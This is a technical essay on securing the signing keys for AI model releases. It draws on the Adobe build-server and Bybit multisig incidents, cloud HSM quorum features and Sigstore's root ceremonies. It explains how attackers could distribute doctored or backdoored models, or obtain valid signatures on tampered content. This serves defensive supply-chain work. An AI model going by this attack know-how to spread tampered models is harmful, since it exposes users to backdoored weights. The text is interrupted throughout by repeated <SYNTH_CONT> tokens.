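Storm-0558 could send a forged token straight to Microsoft. Someone who steals a model release key still has to get a doctored model onto a user's computer. Suppose that 1,000 people download a model, 800 from the official site and 200 from mirrors, and that one in ten checks the signature with a public key they already have. The table shows how many the attacker could deceive:

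| Attacker controls | Without the release key | With the release key |
|---|---|---|
| No download channel | 0 | 0 |
| All the mirrors | 180 | 200 |
| The official site | 720 | 800 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and they make the key look less valuable than it is. Stealing it adds only 20 or 80 victims, but those are the users who check signatures. They probably include companies and government agencies that refuse to run unsigned models, and a spy agency might want to reach them more than everyone else combined. The table also assumes that users did not get the public key from the same site as the model.

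The first row covers only people who go looking for the model. A thief who controls no existing channel could create a new one, for example by opening an account with a similar name on a model-sharing site or sending a company a "preview" of the next release. A quantised version would make good bait, because users often get those from third parties and would not expect its files to match the original. In each case, a valid signature would help overcome the suspicion an unfamiliar source should arouse. The thief could also sign false test results or a false model card.

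A thief with only the release key could not change the files on the official site or read the publisher's unreleased weights. Altered files would still fail a check against a genuine manifest that a user had saved. Models on company servers don't usually update themselves, so the thief would have to persuade someone to install the new version.

Revoking a stolen subordinate key limits the damage, but a thief with the root key can keep certifying new ones, so revoking them one by one doesn't stop the thief. A thief can also publish the key, as Money Message did with MSI's. Anyone who runs a mirror could then sign a doctored model, and new users could no longer rely on a signature from that key to verify where a model came from.

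## Adobe and Bybit: valid signatures on the wrong content

In July 2012, attackers obtained valid Adobe signatures on three malicious files, although Adobe's private key never left its HSM. In February 2025, several people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction on their own hardware devices and unknowingly gave thieves control of about $1.5 billion. An HSM does little to prevent key misuse like this, so someone has to check the content of each request before the device signs it.

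### Adobe's build server

Adobe signed its Windows programs with a certificate from the certificate authority VeriSign. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists the malicious files and the times of their signatures:

| File | Purpose | Signed (US Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| myGeeksmail.dll | Apparently a malicious add-on for web servers | 25 July, 20:48:59 |
| libeay32.dll | An encryption library for the password tool below | 26 July, 20:44:13 |
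| PwDump7.exe | Extracts password hashes from Windows | 26 July, 20:44:40 |

*Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes at length from Adobe's blog statement about the intrusion. The attackers probably broke into another Adobe computer first and then moved to a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. The build server needed signatures for its work, and the attackers used it to submit their own files through the same protocol as genuine software. The server's settings fell short of Adobe's standards, but nobody had noticed this when giving it access to the signing service.

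Adobe had also restricted the server so that it could request signatures but had no other rights over keys, and could reach the source code of only one product. Adobe found no malicious changes to that code. But the attackers got a signature on a password-stealing tool, so the signing service evidently didn't check whether a file belonged to that product, or even to Adobe. Red Hat's HSM had probably signed a Trojan horse in a similar way in 2008.

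When SecurityWeek asked whether anyone had stolen the certificates, an Adobe spokesperson answered, "Definitely not!" The denial rests on Adobe's own investigation, but it fits the small number of known files, all signed within 24 hours. Someone with a copy of the key could have kept signing files for months.

Adobe announced the problem on 27 September, 64 days after the first malicious signature. It revoked the certificate on 4 October, which gave administrators a week to prepare. The revocation covered only programs signed on or after 10 July, about two weeks before the first malicious signature, so older programs stayed valid. Adobe could set this cutoff because its signatures carried timestamps, which OMS signatures made with a held key lack.

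Revocation gave only limited protection. One of Esler's readers quotes Adobe's finding that Windows still ran the malicious files after a tester marked the certificate as untrusted.

Adobe shut down its old signing system immediately. According to The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012), a person working offline checked every file before the temporary replacement signed it. A model publisher with few releases could work this way permanently.

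### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a multi-signature wallet made by the company Safe. The wallet is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that moves money only after enough listed people have signed. Bybit required at least three signatures, each from a different key, so a thief with one stolen key could not have emptied the wallet. Its signers used hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and ask the owner to confirm each signature.

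The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. They attacked Safe first. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that on 4 February the hackers compromised the laptop of a Safe developer, who had downloaded a project whose name suggested a stock-investment simulator. They bypassed the multi-factor login by hijacking the developer's active cloud sessions. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, they added malicious code to Safe's systems on 17 February, four days before the theft.

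The code changed how Safe's website handled Bybit's transactions, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain:

1. It checked whether the wallet and signer were Bybit's. For everyone else, the website worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that Bybit's staff had entered.
3. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
4. After the signer approved, it put the original transfer back and attached the signature on the false one.

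In the false transaction, the attackers had changed the destination and switched a setting called "operation" from 0 to 1. With 0, the wallet sends money or a message to another program, while with 1, it runs that program's code and gives it full control over the wallet's data. The attackers' program had a function named "transfer" that moved no money but made the wallet run their code from then on, which allowed them to empty it.

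### Why three signatures did not help

All the signers relied on the same website. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said the site had displayed the correct address and data to everyone. He had not checked the data on his Ledger hardware wallet before approving. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports instead that he admitted he had not verified it "fully".

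A full check would have been difficult because, depending on the model, a hardware wallet would have shown either a list of technical fields or just a hash. The fields included the change from 0 to 1. But Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a genuine transaction of that kind on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the change might still have approved it.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) names the compromise of Safe and the failure to check on a separate device as immediate causes of the theft. It also says that expecting ordinary users to make such checks is unrealistic. The method in Schubotz's *How to verify Safe transactions on a hardware wallet*, an older guide published by Safe, supports this view. The user looks up the transaction's details on one website, calculates a hash on another, hashes the result again with another tool and compares the final hash with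 the one on the Ledger's screen. A match proves that the device is signing those details, but not that the details are harmless.

A quorum can also make each person less careful. Suppose each of three approvers makes a proper comparison 70% of the time. The chance that none of them does is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If each relies on the other two and compares only 30% of the time, the chance rises to 0.7³, or about 34%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how adding approvers could weaken a publisher's checks.

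### How a model release differs from a transfer

Bybit could not reverse the transaction once the blockchain had accepted it. A false signature on a model release does no harm until someone relies on it, so the publisher can wait a day between signing and publishing and use that time to check the signature log.

Trail of Bits recommends a standard that would let hardware wallets describe a transfer in plain words, such as "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC". No device can show 131 GB of weights in a readable form. Approvers of a model can only compare its digest with one they obtained another way, but that comparison is exact and doesn't require them to interpret any code.

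*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) notes that European payment rules require an approval code that works only for one amount and one payee. The paper proposes a similar rule for cryptocurrency, in which independent signers work out what the exact bytes would do before approving them. For a model, each approver can hash the files independently and approve only the resulting digest.

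### Testing five controls against both attacks

| Control | Adobe | Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers calculate the digest on separate machines, from a second build or copy | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it if they compared the result with the device |
| The approver's device displays the digest | No effect on automatic signing | Not enough unless signers check it |
| The signing service accepts only listed digests | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it before the last signature, but not after |
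| Signatures are counted and logged where outsiders can see them | Might have shortened the 64 days | Useful only if someone reacted before the third signature |
| Test signing uses a different key and system | Would have helped if the server had access only to test signing | Does not apply |

Independent calculation is the strongest of these controls, because a second build of an Adobe product would not have produced a password-stealing tool. To do this at Bybit, the signers would have had to enter the intended transfer on a computer that did not use Safe's website. Safe now advises customers to use separate devices and several checking tools, and its April 2026 guide warns them not to sign anything they can't verify.

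A list of permitted requests has to contain digests, and whoever controls the build server must be unable to add one. Adobe's service in effect had a list of permitted machines, and the attackers used one of them.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service could have checked Bybit's transactions against a policy. That check would have had to happen before the last person signed, because Safe's wallet program accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it. The attackers submitted the false one themselves. A model publisher can enforce its list more easily because every request passes through the signing service on the way to the HSM.

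A screen is useful only if the approver compares the entire digest. *EthClipper* (2021) describes an attack in which malware substitutes a payment address chosen to pass the owner's check on a hardware wallet. The researchers could do this with ordinary retail equipment. Someone comparing two 64-character digests might likewise check only the first and last four characters. An attacker could keep changing an unimportant line in a model's documentation until those eight characters matched. That would take about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts, or roughly seven minutes at ten million a second. Because an attacker can't practically match all 64 characters, software should compare the full digests.

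### Logging what the HSM signs

A useful log records the digest, time, requester and approvers for each signature. The signing service normally writes this log, so an intruder who controls the service can leave out an entry. The publisher should compare this log with the HSM's own log, and keep copies on a computer that the service's administrators can't alter.

Adobe's investigators found evidence linking the build server to the malicious signatures, but they were looking after the fact. Three extra signatures are easy to overlook in an automatic build system, which is another reason to keep test builds off the release key.

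The publisher can also post each digest publicly a day before the release. Employees can then object to a digest that matches no planned model, and outsiders can later ask about one that never became a release. Posting the digest discloses that a release is coming, but nothing about the weights.

Bybit's case shows that a public record needs someone to monitor it. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) lists the failure to monitor approvals in real time among the exchange's weaknesses. Rivas and colleagues point out that anyone could read the signatures through Safe's public interface. After the first approval, Safe's records probably paired the genuine transfer with a signature that did not match it, so an automatic check could have raised an alarm. Safe has since added such a check. The attackers might have evaded such a check by storing the false transaction and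 changing what the website displayed.

### Approving one model with three people

Suppose a laboratory wants to release a 131 GB model. As soon as training ends, the training cluster hashes the final weights and sends the digests to storage where it can add records but can't change them. A build machine converts the weights to their release format, adds the tokenizer and configuration files, and produces an OMS manifest. Three approvers then work on separate computers:

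- The training lead checks the original weights against the first digests and repeats the build.
- The release engineer downloads the finished files from the private area where the laboratory keeps them before publication.
- The head of testing uses the copy of the finished files that went through the final tests.

Each computer produces its own manifest and hashes it. The approvers have to agree beforehand on the file order and manifest format, because any difference changes the digest. They should not all use the same program to calculate the digest, a precaution that *Secure Multisig Safe Verification* recommends for cryptocurrency signers.

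Each approver computes the digest on their own computer, signs it using a hardware token with a screen, and reads it to the other two by phone. The signing service contacts the HSM only if all three digests match the one in the build machine's request. Because the service does not show approvers a digest to accept, an approver who skips the computation has nothing to sign and cannot approve blindly.

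Copying 131 GB over a one-gigabit connection takes about 18 minutes, and the computer can hash the files as they arrive. If each of the three approvers needs an hour, the release takes three person-hours, much of it spent waiting.

**An attacker on the build machine** has the same access as Adobe's intruders. They can swap a weight file and request a signature, but the training lead's build gives a different digest, so the service rejects the request and the attacker can only delay the release. The other two approvers would not notice the swap, because both their copies came from the build machine. The training lead's approval therefore has to be compulsory, and accepting any three approvers from a larger group would be weaker.

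The second build also won't reveal tampering if both computers fetch the same doctored conversion script. The training lead should use a version of the script that another employee has reviewed, and get it from somewhere the build machine can't write to.

An attacker who controls one approver's laptop can make it produce a false digest, but the service then detects a mismatch and stops the release. If the attacker controls both the training lead's laptop and the build machine, though, all four digests can match a doctored model, so compromising two computers would be enough to get past three approvers. The laboratory could prevent this by having a second person repeat the build from the original weights, which would take perhaps another hour.

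An attacker who controls the signing service can skip the comparison and send any digest to the HSM. To prevent this, the HSM could require the approvers' tokens for every signature, or users' software could require three separate signatures, as Bybit's wallet program did. Otherwise the laboratory must rely on the HSM's log to find the extra signature before someone uses it.

The training lead's check of the original weights also catches an attacker on the training cluster who changes the weights after the first digests are stored. If the attacker changes them earlier, the first digests are computed from the altered weights, and every later copy matches. All three approvers do their work correctly, and the HSM signs the altered model.

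The laboratory can reduce this gap by hashing each checkpoint as soon as the cluster writes it. The attacker would then have to interfere earlier, for example by altering the training data or the program that writes the checkpoints. Comparing digests cannot detect such interference, and the final tests might also miss a backdoor.

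## Cloud key services: renting the hardware module

Adobe's HSM signed malware because the request came from a computer that had permission. A publisher that rents an HSM relies on the cloud provider's account system to check whether a request has permission. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out HSMs, and a publisher that already uses one of these clouds can set up a signing key there within an hour.

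In an ordinary cloud key management service (KMS), many customers share the provider's HSMs, and each customer can see and use only its own keys. With a dedicated HSM, the provider reserves a device, or an isolated part of several devices, for one customer, who takes on some of the administration. AWS's shared service is KMS, and its dedicated service is CloudHSM. Google sells both kinds through Cloud KMS, and Azure's dedicated service is Managed HSM.

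### One signature in AWS KMS

Suppose the publisher of the 131 GB model described earlier keeps a P-384 release key in AWS KMS. A signature would go roughly as follows:

1. A release engineer logs in through the company's single sign-on. AWS accepts that login and issues temporary credentials, which allow the engineer to submit a release to the signing service but not to use the key.
2. The signing service checks that the approvers have agreed on the release, then hashes the manifest in its signing wrapper.
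3. The service sends KMS the 48-byte digest and the name of the key, using credentials of its own.
4. KMS compares the caller's identity with the key's policy and the account's other rules. If they allow the request, an HSM signs the digest.
5. KMS returns a signature of about 100 bytes, and the service puts it in the bundle beside the model.
6. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the request.

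The signing service needs to keep its own log of every digest, because the publisher shouldn't rely on CloudTrail to identify the model. Staff can then compare this log with CloudTrail's count of signatures.

Step 3 changes if the key uses ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant method that AWS (2025) added to KMS in June 2025 for long-lived firmware and code signatures. KMS accepts ML-DSA messages of up to 4 KB, according to AWS, and the manifest in this example is about 6 KB. The signing service must therefore calculate a 64-byte value from the manifest and the public key, and send that instead. The signature is the same as if KMS had received the whole manifest, so users need no special software to check it. But the 64-byte value differs from the SHA-256 digest that approvers might read to one another by phone, so the approvers' computers must calculate the 64-byte value too.

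AWS KMS offers all three strengths of ML-DSA, including the ML-DSA-87 that the NSA accepts, in HSMs certified at FIPS 140-3 Level 3. AWS's *Migrating to post-quantum cryptography* lists ML-DSA in CloudHSM only as a preview, and AWS warns that it fails with OpenSSL versions older than 3.5. Google introduced previews of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in early 2025, at first only for keys held in software, while Azure Managed HSM has mainly offered RSA and elliptic curves. Google and Azure may have added more since. AWS (2025) announced KMS support for Ed25519, a popular elliptic-curve method, in November 2025, but the model-signing tool accepts only the NIST curves.

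### Who has to agree to a signature

All three providers advertise multi-person control for their dedicated HSMs, but only CloudHSM can apply it to individual signatures.

| Service | Who can request a signature | What can require several people |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | An account or role with permission | Only what the customer builds into its signing service |
| AWS CloudHSM | A user registered in the HSM | Signing with a key, wrapping it or sharing it |
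| Google single-tenant HSM | An account with permission | Managing the HSM |
| Azure Managed HSM | An account with the right role | Recovering the HSM after a disaster |

In CloudHSM, the customer sets a key's quorum when generating or importing the key, as AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* explains. The quorum can't exceed the number of HSM users who share the key. To sign, a user needs a token that enough of the others have approved with their own keys. The command reference ties this token to a type of operation, not to a particular file. Before relying on the quorum, a publisher should test whether an approved token works for only one digest or for any. If it works for any, the keyholders could approve a genuine model and see a different one signed, much as happened to Bybit's staff with their transaction.

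The quorum also fits poorly with existing software. JordiCJ asked about this on AWS's support forum, in *M of N authentication for signing encrypting operations*. The CloudHSM team replied several years ago that PKCS #11 had no reasonable way to handle quorums, so people should use the command line. If that still holds, the model-signing tool can't use a key that requires a quorum, because it reaches HSMs through PKCS #11. The publisher would have to sign on the command line and assemble the bundle with its own program.

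Google's quorum approves changes to the HSM. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* requires at least three members and at least two approvals, and the members sign with keys they created outside Google's systems. Each proposal expires after 24 hours. But once the HSM is running, a single staff member with ordinary permissions can create keys and sign with them without the quorum's approval.

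The customer can add members later but can't change the number of approvals required. A publisher that starts with 2 of 3 and adds three colleagues ends up with 2 of 6. In the earlier calculation, that raised the chance of a compromised quorum from 0.12% to 0.57%.

A publisher with few releases could still use Google's quorum to restrict signing. According to Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, disabling and re-enabling the HSM both require the quorum, and no key in it works while it is disabled. The publisher could keep the HSM disabled between releases, so that nobody could sign until the quorum re-enabled it. Any authorised account could sign anything while it is enabled.

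The quorum must also renew the HSM at least every 120 days, or Google disables it. That means 30 to 40 renewals over ten years. If the members lose too many of their keys, Google can't help them, but the HSM keeps working until its next renewal deadline. This gives the publisher up to 120 days to create a new release key elsewhere and sign an announcement of it with the old one.

### How one Azure administrator could copy the HSM

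Azure's quorum protects a file called the security domain, which contains what is needed to rebuild the HSM. The customer supplies at least three public keys, and Azure encrypts the file so that a chosen number of the matching private keys can open it. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* tells customers to keep those private keys offline, on separate storage devices in different places, and explains that Microsoft can't recover the file for them.

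One administrator may be able to get around all this. Microsoft explains in its documentation for Azure's service in China that someone with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again under a new set of keys, which lets a customer replace keys it has lost. The same role can also make a full backup of the HSM, according to Microsoft's *Full backup and restore and selective key restore*. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could apparently supply their own keys, download the security domain and the backup, and restore the release key to their own HSM. Microsoft warns that a person with a compromised security domain could create a new HSM and use the key backups.

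That would be key theft, even though the private key never left an HSM in readable form. The global service presumably works the same way. Microsoft recommends setting an alert for every download of the security domain and granting the Administrator role only temporarily. A publisher should set up both controls before it creates the release key.

### Deleting a key, or taking it elsewhere

Neither AWS KMS nor Google's key service lets a customer export a private key generated there. This prevents an attack like the one on Azure, but it also ties the key to the provider. An Azure customer can restore a key only to an HSM with the same security domain, so that key can't leave Azure either. According to the AWS FAQ, however, CloudHSM customers can move a key to most commercial HSMs in wrapped form, unless they marked it as non-exportable when they created it. Given eMudhra's experience, anyone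 who moves a key this way should make a test signature and check it with the original public key.

AWS advises creating a new key in the new HSM and having the offline root certify it, which avoids the transfer. A publisher without a root could generate its key in an HSM that it owns and import a copy into the cloud, but it would then have to protect the key in two places.

Deletion is a greater danger for a publisher that has only one key. When a customer schedules a KMS key for deletion, AWS deletes it after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, which the customer chooses. Staff can cancel the deletion during that period, but AWS can't recover the key afterward. The key stops signing as soon as someone schedules its deletion. A company that signs constantly would notice within minutes, but a publisher with four releases a year might not try to sign anything for three months. Such a publisher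 needs an automatic alert that reaches several people, including during holidays.

CloudHSM's quorum does not cover key deletion. AWS lists signing, wrapping and sharing among the operations that can require approval from several people, but an HSM user can delete a key with one command. AWS backs up the HSMs every day, so the publisher could probably restore the key if it noticed the deletion in time. For Azure, Microsoft advises customers to turn on purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently deleting an HSM before a retention period ends.

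The publisher must also keep the cloud account open for as long as it needs the key. Google warns that deleting the project that contains a single-tenant HSM makes the HSM's keys unrecoverable. The publisher could therefore lose the key permanently if a payment card expires or an administrator deletes a project that looks unused.

### The login as the gate to the key

Users can check a model signed with a cloud key using only the public key, without contacting the cloud provider. The publisher, however, depends on an outside identity system each time it signs. A publisher that chose a release key to avoid relying on Google or GitHub logins now relies on a Google, Amazon or Microsoft login instead. Anyone who gets into an account with permission to use the key can obtain valid signatures. The provider's login system can also fail, as it did in 2023, when hackers used a stolen Microsoft key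 to forge logins to other people's mailboxes.

Cloud signing leaves the publisher with a weaker record than keyless signing does. Users' software accepts a keyless signature only if it appears in a public log, whereas the record of a cloud signature is kept in the publisher's own account. Outsiders can't see that record, and an intruder with enough control of the account could turn off logging. Google and Azure customers also have to switch on the logs that record individual uses of a key. CloudHSM sends its device logs to a different AWS service from CloudTrail, so the publisher should make a test signature and check whether it is logged, and where.

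CloudHSM is a partial exception because the HSM has its own users and passwords, which AWS can't see or reset. An intruder who controls the publisher's entire AWS account can delete the HSMs but can't sign without one of those passwords. This protection disappears if the signing service stores the password in the same account. If there are only a few releases a year, a person can type the password in each time instead.

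Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* argues that its permission system is less prone to mistakes than one a customer builds around its own HSM. Google is selling the service, but the point is fair, since eMudhra wrote its own transfer script and Adobe configured its own build server.

A publisher can make the login harder to abuse in several ways:

- **A separate account** that contains only the key and the signing service. A break-in at the training cluster then doesn't lead straight to the key. But the people who administer all of the company's accounts may be able to change the rules in this one.
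- **Hardware security keys** for every person who can log in. They defeat fake login pages, but not malware that takes over a session after the login, which is how the Bybit hackers got into Safe's cloud account. The signing service is a program and can't touch a security key at all.
- **Divided permissions**, so that whoever changes the key's policy can't sign and whoever signs can't change the policy. Google recommends spreading its proposer, approver and executor roles over at least two people.
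- **Emergency access**, a spare administrator login in a safe, for a day when single sign-on fails. This login bypasses most of the other controls. The publisher should split it between two people, test it once a year and set an alarm for any use.
- **A copy of the logs** in an account that the signing team can't alter.

These measures let fewer people and programs reach the key, but the signing service still can. If an intruder controls the signing service, only CloudHSM, of the four cloud services, can require another person's approval for a signature, through its quorum.

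Azure can also produce an attestation, a signed proof that an HSM generated a key and keeps it inside, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. A publisher could release this proof alongside its certificate, so that users wouldn't have to rely on the publisher's claim that the key is in hardware. The proof would not show who can request signatures.

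### NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime

NVIDIA supports cloud-held keys in AI Cluster Runtime (AICR), a tool that packages configuration files for AI computing clusters. The packages don't contain model weights, but users check their signatures in much the same way as they would check signatures on weights. AICR signs packages only when the user asks, and those signatures are normally keyless. For environments that can't use keyless signing, NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* explains how to sign with a key in AWS, Google or Azure by giving the tool the key's cloud address.

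The simplest way to check such a signature is to give the verifier the same address, which it uses to fetch the public key from the cloud provider. The user then needs a network connection and a login with permission to read the key. That may suit two teams in one company, but not a publisher whose users are strangers. The publisher can instead export the public key once and distribute it as a file.

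| Verification step in AICR | Does it need the network? |
|---|---|
| Hash the files and compare the checksums | No |
| Fetch the public key from its cloud address | Yes, and a login at the provider |
| Read an exported public key from a file | No |
| Check the proof from Sigstore's public log | No, because the package includes the proof |
| Load Sigstore's root keys | Only if the computer has no saved copy |

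An exported public key is also safer for a long-lived release. If the key's address is a movable name, such as an alias, whoever controls the cloud account can point it at another key, and signatures made with that key will pass the user's check. A saved copy of the public key doesn't change, though the user still has to start with a genuine one.

The last two rows show that holding the signing key doesn't by itself make verification independent of Sigstore. By default, AICR checks for an entry in Sigstore's log even when a cloud key signed the file, and it can't yet skip this check. A user on an isolated network therefore has to save Sigstore's root keys beforehand, and Sigstore changes its signing keys a few times a year. An organisation can run a private copy of Sigstore instead. But AICR's highest trust level also requires proof that NVIDIA's automated system built the tool, and that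 proof always relies on the public Sigstore service. By contrast, verifying a model bundle that NVIDIA signs with its release key requires only the certificate.

### What 200 signatures a year would cost

The laboratory in the earlier example needs 192 signatures a year for four releases of 48 manifests each. At about 200 signatures a year, a provider charges very little for a shared key. AWS charges $1 a month for the key and $0.15 for every 10,000 elliptic-curve signatures, which comes to $12.003 a year. An RSA 2048 key in an HSM also costs $12 a year at the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*. Google offers the same key in software for 72 cents a year, so a publisher should check which version it has bought.

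CloudHSM costs $1.60 an hour for each HSM in AWS's example, no matter how often the customer signs. AWS strongly recommends at least two HSMs, which cost $28,032 a year, or about $140 per signature for a customer who signs about 200 times a year.

The table compares both with two small HSMs that the publisher owns. The equipment figure is an assumption: $1,000 for each HSM, $500 for a laptop and $1,000 for two safes, spread over five years. Staff hours are also estimates, priced at $100 an hour, with the initial set-up spread over the same five years. They exclude the time spent checking the models, which is the same in each case.

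| Per year | AWS KMS key | Two CloudHSM devices | Two owned HSMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees or equipment | $12 | $28,032 | $700 |
| Initial set-up (25, 60 and 100 hours in total) | 5 hours | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| Reviewing access and logs | 16 hours | 16 hours | 12 hours |
| Software updates and a restore test | None | 24 hours | Part of the ceremony |
| Yearly ceremony, with 10 hours of preparation | None | None | 30 hours |
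| Fetching the HSM and signing at four releases | None | None | 8 hours |
| **Total hours** | 21 | 52 | 70 |
| **Total cost** | $2,112 | $33,232 | $7,700 |

Staff time makes up almost the whole cost of the KMS key and most of the cost of the owned HSMs. The owned HSMs would have to take another 255 hours of staff time a year to cost as much as CloudHSM.

A publisher that signs rarely can avoid most of CloudHSM's bill. AWS doesn't charge for a cluster with no HSMs in it or for storing its encrypted backups, and it makes a backup whenever the customer removes an HSM. The publisher could run two HSMs, created from the backup, for one day at each release and one day a year for a test. Five days would cost $384, and the total would fall to about $5,600. The publisher should first find out how long AWS keeps the backups, and practise restoring one.

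For a long-lived key, the best value is probably a combination in which the publisher keeps the root key in its own HSMs, holds a ceremony once a year and signs releases with a subordinate key in KMS. On the same assumptions, this costs about $9,000 a year. A breach of the cloud account or a move to another provider would then affect only the subordinate key.

### Public certificates and the 460-day limit

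A publisher can also buy a code-signing certificate from a commercial certificate authority whose root certificate Windows and other systems already trust. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum's rules for these certificates have required the private key to stay in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or a comparable standard. A cloud HSM can satisfy this rule, which has given software companies another reason to rent one.

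The Forum has also cut the maximum life of these certificates from 39 months to 460 days for those issued since 1 March 2026. A publisher would need eight certificates in succession, instead of four, to cover ten years of signing. The limit makes sense for ordinary programs because their signers can add timestamps. An OMS bundle made with a held key has no timestamp, so a strict verifier would reject the model once the certificate expired, perhaps 15 months after its release.

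Model publishers get little in return for these renewals. Windows may warn people about a program from an unknown company, but it doesn't check model weights. The model-signing tool also lets users supply any root certificate. A publisher can therefore run a private certificate chain under its own root and set the validity dates itself, as NVIDIA has done with the 15-year certificate for its hardware measurements. The publisher then loses the outside check on its identity and has to get the root certificate to users safely.

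Cloud providers also sell this service. Since November 2025, AWS has let customers create private certificate authorities that use ML-DSA (AWS, 2025), which a publisher could use to set up a post-quantum chain without buying hardware. But the same cloud login would protect both the root key and the release signing key, so an intruder who controlled the account could certify new signing keys as well as use the existing one.

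## Sigstore: the held key beneath keyless signing

A publisher that needs a Google or Microsoft login to reach its cloud key may question whether it needs a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the post announcing version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine-learning pipeline.

### The case for keyless signing of models

With keyless signing, a thief who breaks into the publisher's network a week after a release finds no signing key to steal. This is a substantial advantage because old keys can still be misused, as when hackers used a Microsoft token-signing key that was seven years old.

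The certificate also names the person or automated job that signed, whereas a release key identifies only the publisher. Like Google, Sigstore aims to have machine-learning frameworks sign models automatically. It also suggests that hubs such as Hugging Face could show on a model's page that its signature is valid.

Sigstore claims that its public log helps ensure a rogue insider can't release models as if the company had signed them. This claim is too strong, because the insider's signature would still be valid and the log would only give the company a chance to notice it. With a held key, however, someone who steals the key can sign without leaving any public trace.

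Keyless signing is also cheap because Sigstore's public service is free. Staff still have to monitor the log and review who can log in. If that took the 16 hours a year assumed earlier for a cloud key, it would cost $1,600, compared with $7,700 for two owned HSMs. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* that older tools left people to manage keys and identify signers, which made signing harder and less secure. Santiago Torres-Arias, a co-author, was a founding keyholder of Sigstore's root, but eMudhra's experience supports the point.

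### How five hardware tokens support every signature

To check a keyless signature, the user's software needs the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and logs. Sigstore keeps the matching private keys, and five people vouch for the public ones with keys on hardware tokens. Sigstore's *root-signing*, an older copy of the project's own description, lists the files involved. The software uses them roughly as follows:

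1. It starts with a saved root file, which lists the five keyholders' public keys and requires signatures from any three of them.
2. It downloads newer root files in order. Three keyholders from the previous version must have signed each new one.
3. It checks two short-lived files, called the snapshot and the timestamp, which prevent an attacker from passing off old files as current.
4. It reads a list of trusted files, also signed by three of the five keyholders. The list covers the certificate authority's certificate and the logs' public keys.
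5. It uses those keys to check the certificate and log entry that came with the model, then checks the signature on the model itself.

Any three keyholders could therefore approve a false certificate authority and false logs, and use them to sign as any publisher. They would still have to get the false files to users. Keyless signing means publishers don't have to keep a long-lived key, but users still depend on long-lived keys that Sigstore's keyholders and operators protect.

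### From a live-streamed ceremony to remote signing

*Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony*, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation post by Dan Lorenc, then at Google, describes the plan for the first ceremony. The five keyholders were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream on 18 June 2021. Viewers would check the public keys as they appeared on GitHub, then help spread copies of the signed root file, with prizes as an incentive. Many independent copies make it harder for an attacker to replace the file unnoticed.

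The five keyholders came from four organisations. Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway worked for Red Hat, Marina Moore for New York University, Torres-Arias for Purdue University and Lorenc for Google. No single employer had the three keyholders needed to change the root.

Sigstore's keyholders sign from their own computers, unlike the DNS root's volunteers, who travel to a guarded room. Sigstore's 2024 playbook specifies five YubiKey hardware tokens and a default threshold of three. It schedules each signing event a month before the root file expires, with a rehearsal the week before the signing. Staff then test the new files on a trial server before releasing them.

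Sigstore's *Merge ceremony branch ceremony/2024-03-12 into main* (2024) records a ceremony at which all five keyholders signed. The new root file was valid for six months. The timestamp file was valid for only seven days, so an automated GitHub job renews it with a key in Google Cloud. Someone who controlled that job could delay updates, but would need signatures from three keyholders to add a false certificate authority.

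Sigstore has since moved this work to tuf-on-ci, a more general tool for managing such files on GitHub. In *Use TUF-on-CI to maintain root-signing*, a Sigstore developer proposed switching gradually, and the team built a test version before importing the real files. According to Sigstore's keyholder manual, each keyholder should now take part in two or three signing events a year, and should carry their YubiKey on longer trips or warn the others. At each event, keyholders read the proposed changes, sign with the YubiKey and send the signature to GitHub.

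If each of the five keyholders spends an hour on each of three events a year, they spend 15 person-hours in total, compared with about 180 a year for the DNS root. Sigstore's process takes less time, but it relies on five personal computers to show the right file. Malware on one of them could trick its keyholder into signing something else, much as happened at Bybit. However, the attacker would need to deceive three keyholders, and the files are short enough for outsiders to read.

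### Incompatible root files and long-serving keyholders

Most incidents in the root's published history involved software that could not read a new file. Sigstore's *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* warned that users of Cosign, its main signing program, would need version 2.2.0 (August 2023) or later to use a root due within a week. The Rust client could not read the new root. The update changed only the version of the file format and left keys and functions the same.

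At an August 2023 meeting, the maintainers of go-tuf (2023), a library that Cosign uses, noted that its specification did not precisely define how to write a public key. Sigstore had changed how it wrote the keyholders' keys, which gave the same token two different identifiers. By 2024, according to Sigstore's playbook, Cosign could no longer start from the first four root files, so a user who had saved the 2021 root would have needed to get a newer one from somewhere else.

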